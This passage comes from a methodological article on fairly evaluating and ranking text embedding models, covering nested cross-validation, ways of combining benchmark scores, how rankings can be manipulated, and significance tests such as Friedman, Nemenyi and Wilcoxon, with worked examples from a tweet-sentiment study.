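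2. Divide the 323 into five parts. For each value of C, train on four parts and score the fifth, then rotate until every part has had its turn. This takes 35 training runs.
3. Pick the C with the best average score, train on all 323 tweets, and score the result once on the 36.
4. Repeat for the other nine folds and average the ten scores.

The whole procedure takes 360 training runs per embedding, which is quick with frozen features. The selected value of C may differ between folds, which is fine because the final score estimates how well the procedure works, including the choice of C. To build a classifier for actual use, one would repeat step 2 on all 359 tweets and train on them with the selected value.

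The same procedure works for choosing the layer, pooling method, standardisation and instruction. However, combining seven settings with four layers, two pooling methods and the option to standardise gives 112 settings to compare. On a dataset of 65 tweets, each of the five inner parts has only about 12 tweets, so the winning setting would depend heavily on luck. A short list of candidates is better for small datasets.

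Each embedding should get the same tuning budget. If developers try 112 settings for their own model and only the default for its rivals, some of its lead will come from the extra tuning. Equal budgets are harder to define across classifiers. Reusens and colleagues allowed up to 30 trials per random seed, which was more than enough to try all seven values of C but only a small sample of the possible settings for XGBoost. An evaluator comparing embeddings can avoid most of this problem by using the same list of settings for every embedding with a given classifier.

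### Which classifier's score to report

The right score to report depends on what readers want to know. A fixed logistic regression, with C tuned, shows how much information a simple classifier can extract from an embedding. It takes little compute, is easy to reproduce, and suits readers who plan to use a simple classifier themselves.

Someone who plans to try several classifiers and keep the best will care more about each embedding's best result. The classifier should then be chosen within the nested procedure. In the tweet study's lists of best results per dataset, the classifier was chosen after the test scores were known, so those accuracies are slightly too high, although every representation was tested with the same five classifiers.

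Publishing the scores for every embedding with every classifier lets readers look up their own case and see reversals like static RoBERTa's. It also gives authors more results to choose from when they write the abstract, so they should decide on the main score before running the comparison.

### When fine-tuning is the fairer comparison

If users will fine-tune the model, the evaluator should fine-tune it too, because results from frozen features can favor the wrong model. On the private dataset of Augustyniak and colleagues, MPNet beat XLM-R with frozen features but lost to it after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is also the fairer test when a paper claims that one model is better than another in general, since frozen features show only part of what a model can do. But fine-tuning takes far more compute, and the results can vary with the random seed, so the evaluator should run each model several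 times.

Barreto and colleagues also tried a method between the two. They continued training the models to predict hidden words in unlabelled tweets, then used the features frozen as before. After 1.5 million tweets, contextual RoBERTa's accuracy with the SVM rose from 69.15% to 77.97% on the Hobbit dataset and from 78.45% to 91.75% on Aisopos. BERTweet, which had already been trained on tweets, reached its best overall accuracy with the SVM after only 25,000 more. A comparison that adapts one model this way should give the others the same training.

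A fine-tuned large model does not always beat a simple classifier. Reusens and colleagues compared eleven methods on 20 datasets covering topics, fake news, emotion, sarcasm and positive or negative sentiment. A BiLSTM, a network that reads text in both directions, had the best average rank by macro-F1 (3.2). Logistic regression on TF-IDF came second (4.2), ahead of fine-tuned RoBERTa (4.75), but the differences between the three were not significant. Logistic regression on TF-IDF had the best average rank for topics and fake news, where particular words can indicate the class.

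RoBERTa's average rank hides large wins and some very poor results. These are the macro-F1 scores on the four datasets of positive and negative texts:

| Dataset | Logistic regression, TF-IDF | Logistic regression, fastText | BiLSTM | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| SST-2 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Movie Review | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Customer Reviews | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

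RoBERTa scores highest on the first three datasets, but its score drops sharply on the fourth, Customer Reviews. The researchers attribute this to the dataset's unequal class sizes, but the BiLSTM handled the same imbalance. On two of the sarcasm datasets, RoBERTa gave nearly every text the same label, which suggests that the fine-tuning itself failed. Someone building a real system would probably notice this and retrain the model with other settings. The study is therefore good evidence that simple classifiers are a strong and reliable baseline, but weaker evidence that they match a successfully fine-tuned model on sentiment.

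## Combining the scores into one ranking

The tweet study tested 14 static representations on 22 datasets with five classifiers, which gives 1,540 accuracies. Picking a winner requires a rule for combining them. The rules differ mainly in whether they count the size of a lead and in how much one dataset can affect the result.

### Five common rules

The simplest way to rank models is by their mean score over the datasets. The mean gives a one-point gain the same weight on every dataset, so a rise from 56% to 57% on the sarcasm tweets counts as much as a rise from 92% to 93% on the Hobbit tweets. Equal weighting is harder to justify when the datasets have different numbers of labels, because guessing gets about 50% right with two balanced labels but only 20% with five. It is even harder to justify when some scores are accuracies and others are correlations, as on MTEB. *MTEB-BR* reports scores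 for random embeddings, which show how much the baseline varies between kinds of task.

Another rule ranks models by wins, the number of datasets on which each model comes first. This works with any mixture of metrics but ignores every place below first, so a model that always comes second has no wins. Two strong, similar models also take wins from each other.

The average rank uses all the places but still ignores the size of each lead. With the SVM, SSWE leads by 14.3 points on the sarcasm tweets and by 0.01 points on Narr, and both leads count as one place. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues object in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) that many people would prefer a model that usually loses by a trivial amount and occasionally wins by a lot, while the average rank strongly favours the other model.

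The Borda count comes from voting theory. Each dataset's ranking of the models counts as one ballot. With 14 models, first place earns 13 points, second place 12 and last place none, and the model with the most points across all datasets wins.

The pairwise win rate is the share of datasets on which one model beats another. With the SVM, static BERT beats Emo2Vec on 14 of the 22 datasets, a win rate of 64%. A model's mean win rate is the average of its win rates against all the other models.

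The average rank, the Borda count and the mean win rate always produce the same order, provided that ties count as half a win. With m models and n datasets:

Borda points = n(m − average rank)

Mean win rate = (m − average rank)/(m − 1)

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023), a paper on benchmarks with missing scores, even defines the Borda count as a sum of ranks. Here are the results for six of the 14 representations, using the SVM's accuracy:

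| Representation | Mean accuracy (%) | Wins | Average rank | Borda points | Mean win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static RoBERTa | 83.6 | 9 | 2.57 | 251.5 | 87.9 |
| w2v-Edin | 83.0 | 1 | 4.32 | 213 | 74.5 |
| w2v-GN | 82.2 | 1 | 5.30 | 191.5 | 67.0 |
| Emo2Vec | 82.0 | 4 | 7.00 | 154 | 53.8 |
| Static BERT | 81.9 | 0 | 5.32 | 191 | 66.8 |
| SSWE | 80.1 | 4 | 9.11 | 107.5 | 37.6 |

Static RoBERTa ranks first under every rule when the SVM is the only classifier, but the lower ranks depend on the rule. Emo2Vec has a slightly higher mean than static BERT and four more wins, but its average rank is almost two places worse.

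Some rules fall between counting wins and averaging ranks. *ChemTEB* (2024), which ranked 34 embedding models on chemistry texts, gives a model 1/(10 + rank) points for each dataset. Moving from second place to first therefore adds about four times as much as moving from 14th to 13th. This rule suits readers who mainly want to know which models are often near the top.

### How one small dataset moves a mean

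Emo2Vec has a higher mean than static BERT only because of the irony dataset, where it scores 18 points higher, a difference of about 12 tweets out of 65. Without that dataset, static BERT's mean is 82.9% and Emo2Vec's is 82.2%.

The sarcasm dataset has a similar effect on the gap between first and second place. Static RoBERTa's mean over all 22 datasets is 0.55 points higher than w2v-Edin's, but it scores 12.9 points lower on the sarcasm dataset, which has only 71 tweets, about 0.15% of the study's total. Without that dataset, static RoBERTa's mean is 84.9% and w2v-Edin's is 83.7%, so the lead more than doubles to 1.19 points.

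A dataset influences the mean score in proportion to how widely the models' scores on it vary, and chance adds to this variation when the dataset is small. The 14 models' accuracies span 39 points on the irony tweets and 33 on the sarcasm tweets, but only five on the 3,467 tweets about celebrities. Using ranks instead of scores limits this influence, because two models can differ by at most 13 places on any dataset.

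Weighting each dataset by its number of tweets would solve this problem, but SemEval-2016 would then have a quarter of the total weight, and the three largest datasets together would have almost half. Another option is to compare medians. Static RoBERTa's median accuracy is 85.2% and w2v-Edin's is 83.8%. A single terrible score hardly affects a median, but that also means the median would hide the score from someone who needs to know about it.

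Dropping a dataset because it changes the result would be cherry-picking. Evaluators can instead recalculate the ranking with each dataset left out in turn and report any models that swap places.

### Three winners from the same scores

The choice of rule affects first place when the results for all five classifiers are combined. Barreto and colleagues did this in several ways for accuracy:

| | Emo2Vec | w2v-Edin | Static RoBERTa |
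|---|---|---|---|
| Wins (out of 110) | **27** | 6 | 23 |
| Sum of ranks over 110 comparisons | **610.5** | 628 | 624.5 |
| Sum of overall positions with the five classifiers | 23 | **22** | 25 |
| Best average rank of any pairing with a classifier (70 pairs) | 21.23 | 14.50 | **9.32** |

Emo2Vec has the best score in the first two rows (higher is better in the first row, lower in the rest). A developer of any of the three embeddings could truthfully describe their own as the best in the study.

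The second and third rows disagree because a final position doesn't show how far apart the embeddings were. With random forest, Emo2Vec has an average rank of 2.1 and its nearest rival has 3.6. Adding up ranks preserves that large lead, but adding up positions counts only Emo2Vec's first place. This change helps w2v-Edin, which leads the third row without coming first with any classifier.

Emo2Vec's lead in the second row is also tiny. Dividing the sums of ranks by 110 gives average ranks of 5.55 for Emo2Vec, 5.68 for static RoBERTa and 5.71 for w2v-Edin. Of Emo2Vec's 27 wins, 17 came with random forest or XGBoost. If random forest is left out because it is the least accurate classifier on average, static RoBERTa leads in all of the first three rows. It then has 23 wins to Emo2Vec's 17, and a sum of ranks of 380.5 compared with 510 for the next lowest.

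The fourth row is the most useful for someone free to choose the classifier, and static RoBERTa with the SVM does best there. Totals over the five classifiers suit someone who considers each equally likely to be used, which must be rare. Barreto and colleagues named all three representations as suitable when the classifier is ignored, and static RoBERTa with the SVM as the best combination.

### How a third model can reverse two others

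A model's average rank depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose that A beats B on three datasets and B beats A on two. A's average rank is (3 × 1 + 2 × 2)/5 = 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A is ahead. Then someone adds a third model, C:

| Model | Place on datasets 1 to 3 | Place on datasets 4 and 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

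B is now ahead, although the scores of A and B have not changed and C is the worst of the three. C outscores A on two datasets, which lowers A's rank by one place on each, and it never outscores B. Removing C would put A back in front. Adding or removing C does not affect the mean scores of A and B.

In the tweet study, for example, w2v-GN is third with the SVM, with a rank sum of 116.5, and static BERT is fourth with 117. Leaving out GloVe-WP, which is 13th of the 14, changes the sums to 115 and 112, so static BERT moves up to third. GloVe-WP had beaten static BERT on five datasets but had beaten w2v-GN on only one and tied with it on another.

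Developers could exploit this by adding a smaller or badly tuned version of a new model to the comparison. The new model would beat the weaker version on almost every dataset, so its rank would rarely drop, but a rival may lose to the weaker version on datasets that suit that type of model. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared methods for classifying time series on 108 datasets and reversed the order of two leading methods by adding a weakened version of one of them. They simulated the weakened version by mixing that method's accuracies with those of a poorer one.

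They recommend focusing on direct comparisons between pairs of models, because adding a third model doesn't change the result. For example, Static BERT beats w2v-GN on 14 of the 22 tweet datasets, whether or not GloVe-WP is included.

Pairwise comparisons do not always produce a ranking. If three datasets rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B on two datasets, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for such cycles among language models tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They used measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters, instead of datasets, and found cycles in 51 subjects. When they averaged ranks, adding a model caused reversals in the ranking in 44 subjects. Both problems may be less common with 22 voters than with three.

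A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 shows that no rule based only on rankings can avoid all such problems. With at least three models and two datasets, no such rule can guarantee all of the following:

- It always produces a consistent order.
- It puts A above B whenever every dataset does.
- It does not let one dataset decide everything.
- It ignores all other models when comparing A with B.

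The theorem covers every possible pattern of rankings, but real scores may not produce the patterns that cause problems. With the SVM, static RoBERTa beats each of the 13 other embeddings on most of the 22 tweet datasets. Emo2Vec beats it most often, on seven datasets.

### Why MTEB uses the Borda count

MTEB's multilingual successor ranks models by Borda count. *MMTEB* justifies this choice by citing earlier research that found the method more robust for comparing language systems. Borda count also avoids adding up scores on different scales. The leaderboard also shows mean scores, which sometimes give a different order. On the multilingual benchmark, multilingual-mpnet-base ranks sixth with a mean of 52.0, while multilingual-e5-small ranks seventh with a mean of 55.5.

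The Borda count gives each dataset one vote, so kinds of task with more datasets have more influence on the ranking. Classification has 43 of the 132 datasets in that benchmark, almost a third of the votes, while assigning several labels to one text has five. *MMTEB* therefore also reports an average that gives every kind of task equal weight. Someone who needs an embedding for only one kind of task can use the scores for that kind instead.

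### Fifteen ways to rank the same models

Gjorgjevikj and colleagues tested how much the rule matters by ranking embedding models in 15 ways. They combined five methods with three ways of weighting the datasets:

- One method is a weighted mean.
- Two methods, TOPSIS and VIKOR, measure how far a model is from an imaginary one with the best score on every dataset.
- Two versions of PROMETHEE II compare models in pairs. One counts every win equally, which with equal weights gives the same order as a Borda count, and the other gives more credit for larger leads.

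One weighting gave every dataset the same weight. The others based the weights on the scores, for example by giving more weight to datasets whose results differ from those of the rest.

The researchers also looked for redundant datasets by grouping those on which the models' scores had a correlation above 0.9. They picked one dataset at random from each group and repeated the selection three times. Five of the nine English datasets for clustering documents fell into one group, which reduced nine votes to five. In *MTEB-BR*, two tasks built on the same Portuguese search collection produce almost identical rankings of the models, with a correlation of 0.97.

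On English classification, all 15 schemes ranked Qwen3-Embedding-8B first, Qwen3-Embedding-4B second and llama-embed-nemotron-8b third. No two of the ten datasets had a correlation above 0.9, so none were removed. The same three models led on grouping English documents, and they still led after correlated datasets were removed.

The rule mattered more for English pair classification, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Qwen3-Embedding-8B and the other leading models ranked much lower when every win counted equally than under the other methods, probably because their high means come from large leads on a few datasets.

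The best model at one kind of task may also not do well across many. Qwen3-Embedding-8B was the best at classification in all five languages, but in most of them it was in the top ten for about four or five of the nine kinds of task. llama-embed-nemotron-8b, the only model to perform well across tasks in all five languages, was in the top ten for about six or seven.

The study used scores from December 2025 and included only open models that had not been trained on the task's datasets, so it provides little evidence about proprietary or newer models. It also treated each score as exact, so some of the stable orderings could still change on new samples of text.

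### How many datasets a developer would have to train on

A developer can also reach first place by training on the test data. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many datasets this would take under four rules. They assumed that training on a dataset raises the model's score there to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged. They repeated the calculation for every model on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the number of datasets needed for a typical (median) model:

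| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Beating every rival on at least half the datasets | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

To raise a mean score, a developer picks the datasets where the model has the most room to improve. If the model trails the leader by an average of d points over n datasets, it needs gains totaling n × d points to match the leader, and large gains on a few datasets may be enough. A mean win rate is harder to raise because even a jump to 100% on one dataset counts only for the models it overtakes on that dataset.

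The tweet scores show how large the difference between using mean scores and average ranks can be. Static BERTweet has the lowest mean of the 14 with the SVM, 77.1%, which is 6.5 points behind static RoBERTa. To close that gap, it would need 143 extra points in total across the 22 datasets. Perfect scores on the irony, sarcasm, person and Sentiment140 datasets would add 162 points and put it first, although those four datasets contain only 934 tweets, about 2% of the total. Under average rank, it would need perfect scores on 15 datasets to come first.

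Stronger models can reach first place by cheating on fewer subjects. When MMLU scores are combined by the mean, 14% of models could take first place by training on the test data of at most five subjects, compared with 5% under the mean win rate. These figures assume perfect scores on those subjects, which makes cheating look easier than it usually is, since leaked test data may help only partly and can harm performance elsewhere. But developers can also gain an advantage without using the test data. On the older English version of MTEB, Chung and colleagues found that the highest-ranked models had reached their scores by training on the benchmark's own tasks.

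These results favour rank-based rules, but only against this kind of manipulation. Adding a weakened rival can also change a mean win rate, and would take far less effort than training on 44 subjects. HELM, a collection of tests for large language models that includes MMLU, originally used the mean win rate because its tests have different metrics. According to Gordienko and colleagues, its 2025 edition used the mean score instead, partly because win rates depend on which models are included and can magnify tiny differences in score.

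### What to publish beside the ranking

The most useful addition to a ranking is the full table of scores, with one row per model and one column per dataset. *MTEB-BR* prints every task score for its top 30 models and puts the scores for all 93 online. With a full table, such as the one the tweet study gives for the SVM, anyone can combine the scores by another rule, remove a dataset or compare two representations. Missing scores should appear as gaps, because a model that skipped the hardest datasets can have an inflated mean.

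A summary should also show how much each model's results vary and how bad they get. The next table does this for five static representations with the SVM. The shortfall is how many points a representation scores below the best of the 14 on a dataset.

| Representation | Lowest place among 14 | Largest shortfall, all 22 datasets | Largest shortfall, 13 datasets with over 1,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
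| Static RoBERTa | 13th | 31.3 | 4.7 |
| w2v-Edin | 8th | 18.4 | 7.5 |
| w2v-GN | 9th | 18.6 | 7.0 |
| Static BERT | 12th | 18.1 | 6.4 |
| Emo2Vec | 14th | 14.3 | 9.7 |

Static RoBERTa has the worst single result of the five, but that result comes from the 71 sarcasm tweets. On the larger datasets, it is never more than 4.7 points behind the leader. Emo2Vec looks safest across all 22 datasets but riskiest when only the larger ones are counted. Its largest shortfall on those larger datasets is on the health care tweets, so someone classifying political tweets would have good reason to avoid it despite its 27 wins.

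## Testing whether the differences are real

With the SVM, static RoBERTa has the best average rank over the 22 tweet datasets, 2.57, and w2v-Edin is second with 4.32. Static RoBERTa might be the better embedding for tweets in general, or its lead might be due to chance in which datasets were used. Statistical tests start by assuming that the models are equally good, which is called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

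### Why the dataset is the unit

The right test depends on the claim. If the claim is about one dataset, the sample is its texts, and McNemar's test is suitable. If it is about tweet datasets in general, the sample is the datasets, so the tweet study has a sample of 22 datasets, not 48,000 tweets. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, built the standard procedure on this distinction and noted that samples of datasets usually contain well under 30.

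If an evaluator instead pooled all 48,000 tweets, a lead of half a point could easily be statistically significant, but only for those 22 collections. Labelling more tweets from the same collections would make each score more precise, but it wouldn't show how the embeddings would do on a new collection.

Ten-fold cross-validation on 22 datasets produces 220 scores per embedding, but these scores are not independent, because any two training sets from the same dataset share eight-ninths of their texts. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) explain in *Time for a Change* that an ordinary t-test on such scores produces false positives far too often. The usual correction replaces 1/n in the variance of the mean with 1/n + (test size ÷ training size). For ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation, this makes the standard error about 3.5 times as large. The corrected test still applies to only one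 dataset.

Demšar's procedure uses one score per model per dataset, usually the cross-validated average. It assumes that each score is reliable, which is doubtful for the tweet study's datasets of 65 and 71 tweets.

### The Friedman test

The first step is to test whether all the models could be equally good. With k models, N datasets and an average rank R for each model, the Friedman statistic is

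χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4]

If the 14 static representations were equally good, each average rank would be close to 7.5, and the part in square brackets would be close to zero. It grows as the average ranks spread out. With the SVM's accuracies, the squared average ranks add up to 866.2, so

χ² = 264/210 × (866.2 − 787.5) = 98.9

The cut-off at the 5% level, from the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 13 degrees of freedom, is 22.4. The statisticians Iman and Davenport showed that this test is too cautious and proposed a correction:

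F = (N − 1)χ²/(N(k − 1) − χ²) = (21 × 98.9)/(286 − 98.9) = 11.1

Here the cut-off is about 1.8, from the F distribution with 13 and 273 degrees of freedom. Both versions of the test reject the hypothesis that all 14 representations are equally good. This is expected, since the comparison includes both static RoBERTa and static BERTweet, and it does not show which representations differ.

### The Nemenyi critical difference

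For that, Demšar recommends the Nemenyi test, which treats two models as different if their average ranks differ by at least the critical difference:

CD = q√(k(k + 1)/6N)

The value of q grows with the number of models, because a large gap is more likely to appear by chance when there are more models. Demšar's table stops at ten models. For 14 models, q is the critical value of the studentized range distribution, 4.743, divided by √2, which gives 3.354. The critical difference is then 3.354 × √(210/132) = 4.23.

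Researchers often present the result as a critical difference diagram. It places the models along a line by average rank, and a bar joins each group whose members are all too close to separate. For the tweet study, the diagram would have four bars:

| From | To | Average ranks | Representations joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static RoBERTa | Static BERT | 2.57 to 5.32 | 4 |
| w2v-Edin | w2v-Araque | 4.32 to 8.43 | 8 |
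| w2v-GN | SSWE | 5.30 to 9.11 | 8 |
| DeepMoji | Static BERTweet | 6.93 to 11.14 | 10 |

Static RoBERTa is significantly better than ten of the other 13 embeddings. Its gap of 4.36 over DeepMoji is only just significant. It does not differ significantly from w2v-Edin, w2v-GN or static BERT. Of the 91 pairs, 23 differ significantly.

w2v-Edin shares a bar with static RoBERTa and another with DeepMoji, although static RoBERTa and DeepMoji differ significantly. In such cases, as Demšar points out, there is too little data to place the model, so the shared bars don't show that w2v-Edin is equal to both. More datasets would help, but slowly, because the critical difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of datasets. If the gap between static RoBERTa and w2v-Edin stayed at 1.75 places, it would take about 129 datasets to reach significance.

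The software's output is worth checking against the formula. Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017), in *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"*, corrected their own comparison of methods for predicting software faults. They had mistaken a statistics package's table of scaled rank differences for average ranks. After the correction, the leading method stayed first, but one baseline rose from the middle of the ranking to a close second. The correction seems to contain another error. It gives a critical difference of about 1.26 places for 135 competitors on 62 datasets, but the formula gives about 30.

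### Static RoBERTa against w2v-Edin

Someone choosing between the top two can ignore the other twelve and compare the pair directly. Three common tests give very different p-values, especially when the sarcasm dataset is included:

| Test | p, all 22 datasets | p, without sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.47 | 0.009 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Sign test | 0.004 | 0.0015 |

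The sign test counts how many datasets each model wins and ignores the size of each win. Static RoBERTa is more accurate on 18 of the 22 datasets, and 22 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, only 0.4% of the time.

The paired t-test divides the average gap by its standard error. Static RoBERTa's 12.9-point loss on the sarcasm tweets lowers the average and raises the standard error. Demšar warns against the t-test because outliers can distort it this way, and because it assumes that the gaps are normally distributed, which is hard to check with so few datasets.

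The Wilcoxon test is a compromise. It ranks the 22 gaps by size, ignoring which embedding won, from 1 for the smallest (0.3 points) to 22 for the largest (the sarcasm tweets). Static RoBERTa's losses are on Narr, Sentiment140, Aisopos and sarcasm, and their ranks add up to 10 + 16 + 18 + 22 = 66. The ranks of its wins add up to 187. If neither embedding were better, both sums would tend towards 126.5. With T as the smaller sum,

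z = (T − N(N + 1)/4)/√(N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24) = −60.5/30.8 = −1.96

This p-value is right at the 5% cut-off. The result is weaker than the sign test's because three of the four losses are among the seven largest gaps. The loss on the sarcasm tweets was 12.9 points, but a loss of five points would have given the same p-value because it would still have ranked 22nd.

Demšar generally prefers the Wilcoxon test because it uses more of the information in the scores. But it assumes that the gaps are distributed symmetrically around their centre, which is questionable here because there is one huge loss among many modest wins. Three of the losses are also on datasets with fewer than 360 tweets, where sampling error alone can move a score by several points. The evidence favours static RoBERTa, but how strongly depends on how much weight one gives to the result on 71 sarcastic tweets.

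### Correcting for 91 comparisons

These p-values would be fair if someone had decided to compare static RoBERTa with w2v-Edin before seeing any results, but the pair is of interest because the two embeddings came first and second of 14. Those 14 embeddings form 91 pairs, and if all were equally good, four or five pairs would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, here 91, so a difference is significant only if its p-value is below 0.00055. This keeps the chance of even one false claim below 5%. The difference between static RoBERTa and w2v-Edin has a p-value of 0.004, so it is no longer significant.

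The Holm correction gives the same guarantee but can find more differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/91, the next smallest with 0.05/90, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. For a p-value of 0.0043 to pass, at least 80 of the 91 pairs would have to pass before it. That cannot happen here because too many pairs in the middle of the ranking are closely matched.

The correction is less severe when there are fewer comparisons. If the researchers had planned from the start to compare static RoBERTa with each of the other 13 models and nothing else, the Bonferroni cut-off would be 0.0038, and the sign test for w2v-Edin would narrowly miss it. The same test would pass under Holm, because eight of the other comparisons have smaller p-values, which raises the cut-off for this one to 0.01. This only works if the plan is made before seeing the results. Picking static RoBERTa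 because it won would rely on comparisons among all the models, and the correction would have to cover those too.

### When other models decide the result

The Nemenyi test has a problem that no correction solves. Because it uses average ranks, adding a third model can change its result for two others. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, illustrate this with five invented algorithms on 20 datasets:

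| Algorithm | Accuracy on datasets 1–10 (%) | Accuracy on datasets 11–20 (%) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 4.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 2.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 1.5 |

A and B each win ten datasets by 30 points, so any test on the two alone gives p = 1. In the full comparison, B's average rank is 1.5 places better, which exceeds the critical difference of about 1.4, so the test treats the difference as significant. This happens because C, D and E all rank between A and B on the first ten datasets, which B wins, and none does on the last ten, which A wins. Each loss therefore puts A four places behind B, while each win puts it only one place ahead.

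Including other models in the comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. The standard error in the Nemenyi formula assumes that all k models are equally likely to finish at any rank. It contains the term k(k + 1)/6, which is 1 for two models and 35 for 14. If an embedding beat a rival on all 22 datasets but always finished one place ahead of it, their average ranks would differ by 1, far below the required 4.23, and the test would find no difference. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues with five algorithms and 20 datasets, the sign test detected a real difference between the two weakest algorithms 94% of the time, while the mean-ranks test detected it less than 5% of the time.

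Both problems affect the tweet study. Here is static RoBERTa against three of its rivals, with p-values before any correction:

| Rival | Gap in average rank | Significant by Nemenyi? | Static RoBERTa's wins out of 22 | Sign test p | Wilcoxon p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w2v-Edin | 1.75 | No | 18 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| Static BERT | 2.75 | No | 21 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| Emo2Vec | 4.43 | Yes | 15 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

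Static RoBERTa beats static BERT on every dataset except sarcasm, and the difference is significant by both pairwise tests even after a Bonferroni correction for 91 pairs. The Nemenyi test doesn't detect this difference because the two models often rank close together. It does detect a difference between static RoBERTa and Emo2Vec, which beats static RoBERTa on seven datasets but often ranks near the bottom when it loses. Reading the diagram alone would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about both pairs.

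Benavoli and colleagues recommend replacing the Nemenyi test with a sign or Wilcoxon test for each pair, followed by a correction for multiple comparisons. In their example, with seven classifiers on 54 datasets, they compared the same two classifiers within ten different groups of four classifiers. The mean-ranks test found a significant difference between the two in seven groups and none in three, while the Wilcoxon p-value was always 0.0002. Large, Lines and Bagnall (2017) followed this advice in *The Heterogeneous Ensembles of Standard Classification Algorithms (HESCA)*, replacing the Nemenyi test with Wilcoxon tests and a Holm correction. *Beyond IID* (2026), which compares 27 methods on 142 tabular datasets, also follows it, using a Friedman test and then Wilcoxon tests on all 351 pairs with a Holm-type correction.

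With the Wilcoxon test, the p-value for a pair doesn't depend on the other models, but the cut-off from Holm's correction does. When Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues replaced one time-series method in their comparison, two other methods became significantly different even though their scores had not changed. Adding a weakened copy of a model can also change the cut-offs, because the original beats the copy so consistently that the pair gets a tiny p-value. The researchers therefore suggest a table that gives the average gap, the wins and losses, and the uncorrected p-value for every pair. The table cannot be manipulated in this way, but readers have to remember that some of the small p-values will be due to chance.

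### Differences too small to matter

A significant difference can still be too small to matter. No two embeddings have exactly the same accuracy, so with enough data a test will find a difference between almost any pair. *Time for a Change*, which Demšar co-wrote ten years after recommending these tests, argues that researchers should abandon them. One of its examples compares two related classifiers on a hepatitis dataset. The p-value fell from 0.077 with 15 cross-validation scores to 0.048 with 100, which made the difference significant, although almost all the gaps between the classifiers were smaller than one percentage point.

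The paper's other main objection is that a p-value is the probability of the data given no difference between the models, whereas someone choosing an embedding wants the probability of a difference given the data. A p-value of 0.05 therefore does not mean that static RoBERTa has a 95% chance of being better. A large p-value also does not show that two models are equally good, since there may just be too few datasets to detect a difference.

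The proposed replacement is a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test. The evaluator first chooses a region of practical equivalence, such as gaps of up to one point, within which the choice of model makes no practical difference. The test then works like this for static RoBERTa and w2v-Edin:

1. Give each of the 22 datasets a random weight, with the weights adding up to 1. This reflects uncertainty about how common each kind of dataset is.
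2. Take every pair of datasets, including each dataset with itself, and average the two gaps.
3. Add up the weight of the pairs whose average favours static RoBERTa by more than a point, favours w2v-Edin by more than a point, or falls in between.
4. Repeat thousands of times and record how often each of the three outcomes has the most weight.

(The full version adds an imaginary dataset with a gap of zero and a small weight, as a prior.)

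With equal weights, 56% of the pairs favour static RoBERTa by more than a point, 15% favour w2v-Edin by more than a point, and 29% favour neither by more than a point. A normal approximation suggests the first outcome would have the most weight in roughly 90% of random draws. Static RoBERTa is therefore probably better by enough to matter, but 90% is somewhat short of the 95% many researchers would want. The result also depends on the width of the region, which the evaluator should choose before seeing the scores.

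A related method, Bayesian hierarchical modelling, can also give positive evidence that two models are equivalent. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) simulated two classifiers with a trivial difference in accuracy. As datasets were added, the ordinary signed-rank test found a significant difference in more of the simulations, reaching about 25% with 50 datasets. The Bayesian model instead gave a higher probability that the two were practically equivalent. It is more conservative, though, and may miss some real differences.

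### Putting magnitudes back into ranks

A 2026 proposal keeps the familiar average rank but makes large defeats count for more. In *MARS* (Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek, 2026), each rank is multiplied by a weight:

weight = (best score − worst score)/(model's score − worst score)

The method multiplies each model's rank on a dataset by a weight, which is 1 for the winner and rises as a model's score approaches the worst on that dataset. The formula would divide by zero for the last-placed model, so that model gets a separate penalty. The method then averages the weighted ranks and rescales the critical difference to match.

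One of its test cases compares three methods on 40 artificial datasets. On 20 of them, A scores 95% and B scores 50%. On the other 20, A scores 94% and B scores 95%. The third method always scores 30%. With ordinary ranks, A and B both average 1.5. The weighted averages are about 1.5 for A and 3.75 for B, which better reflects what most people would want.

Rajabinasab and colleagues describe the method as robust to a few anomalous results, but they tested it only on six artificial scenarios, and the tweet data are a counterexample. On the sarcasm dataset, static RoBERTa is 13th of 14 and only 1.4 points above the worst score, while the best score is 32.7 points above it. Its weight is 22.9 and its weighted rank is 297. This is the effect on its average:

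| Representation | Weighted average, all 22 datasets | Weighted average, without sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
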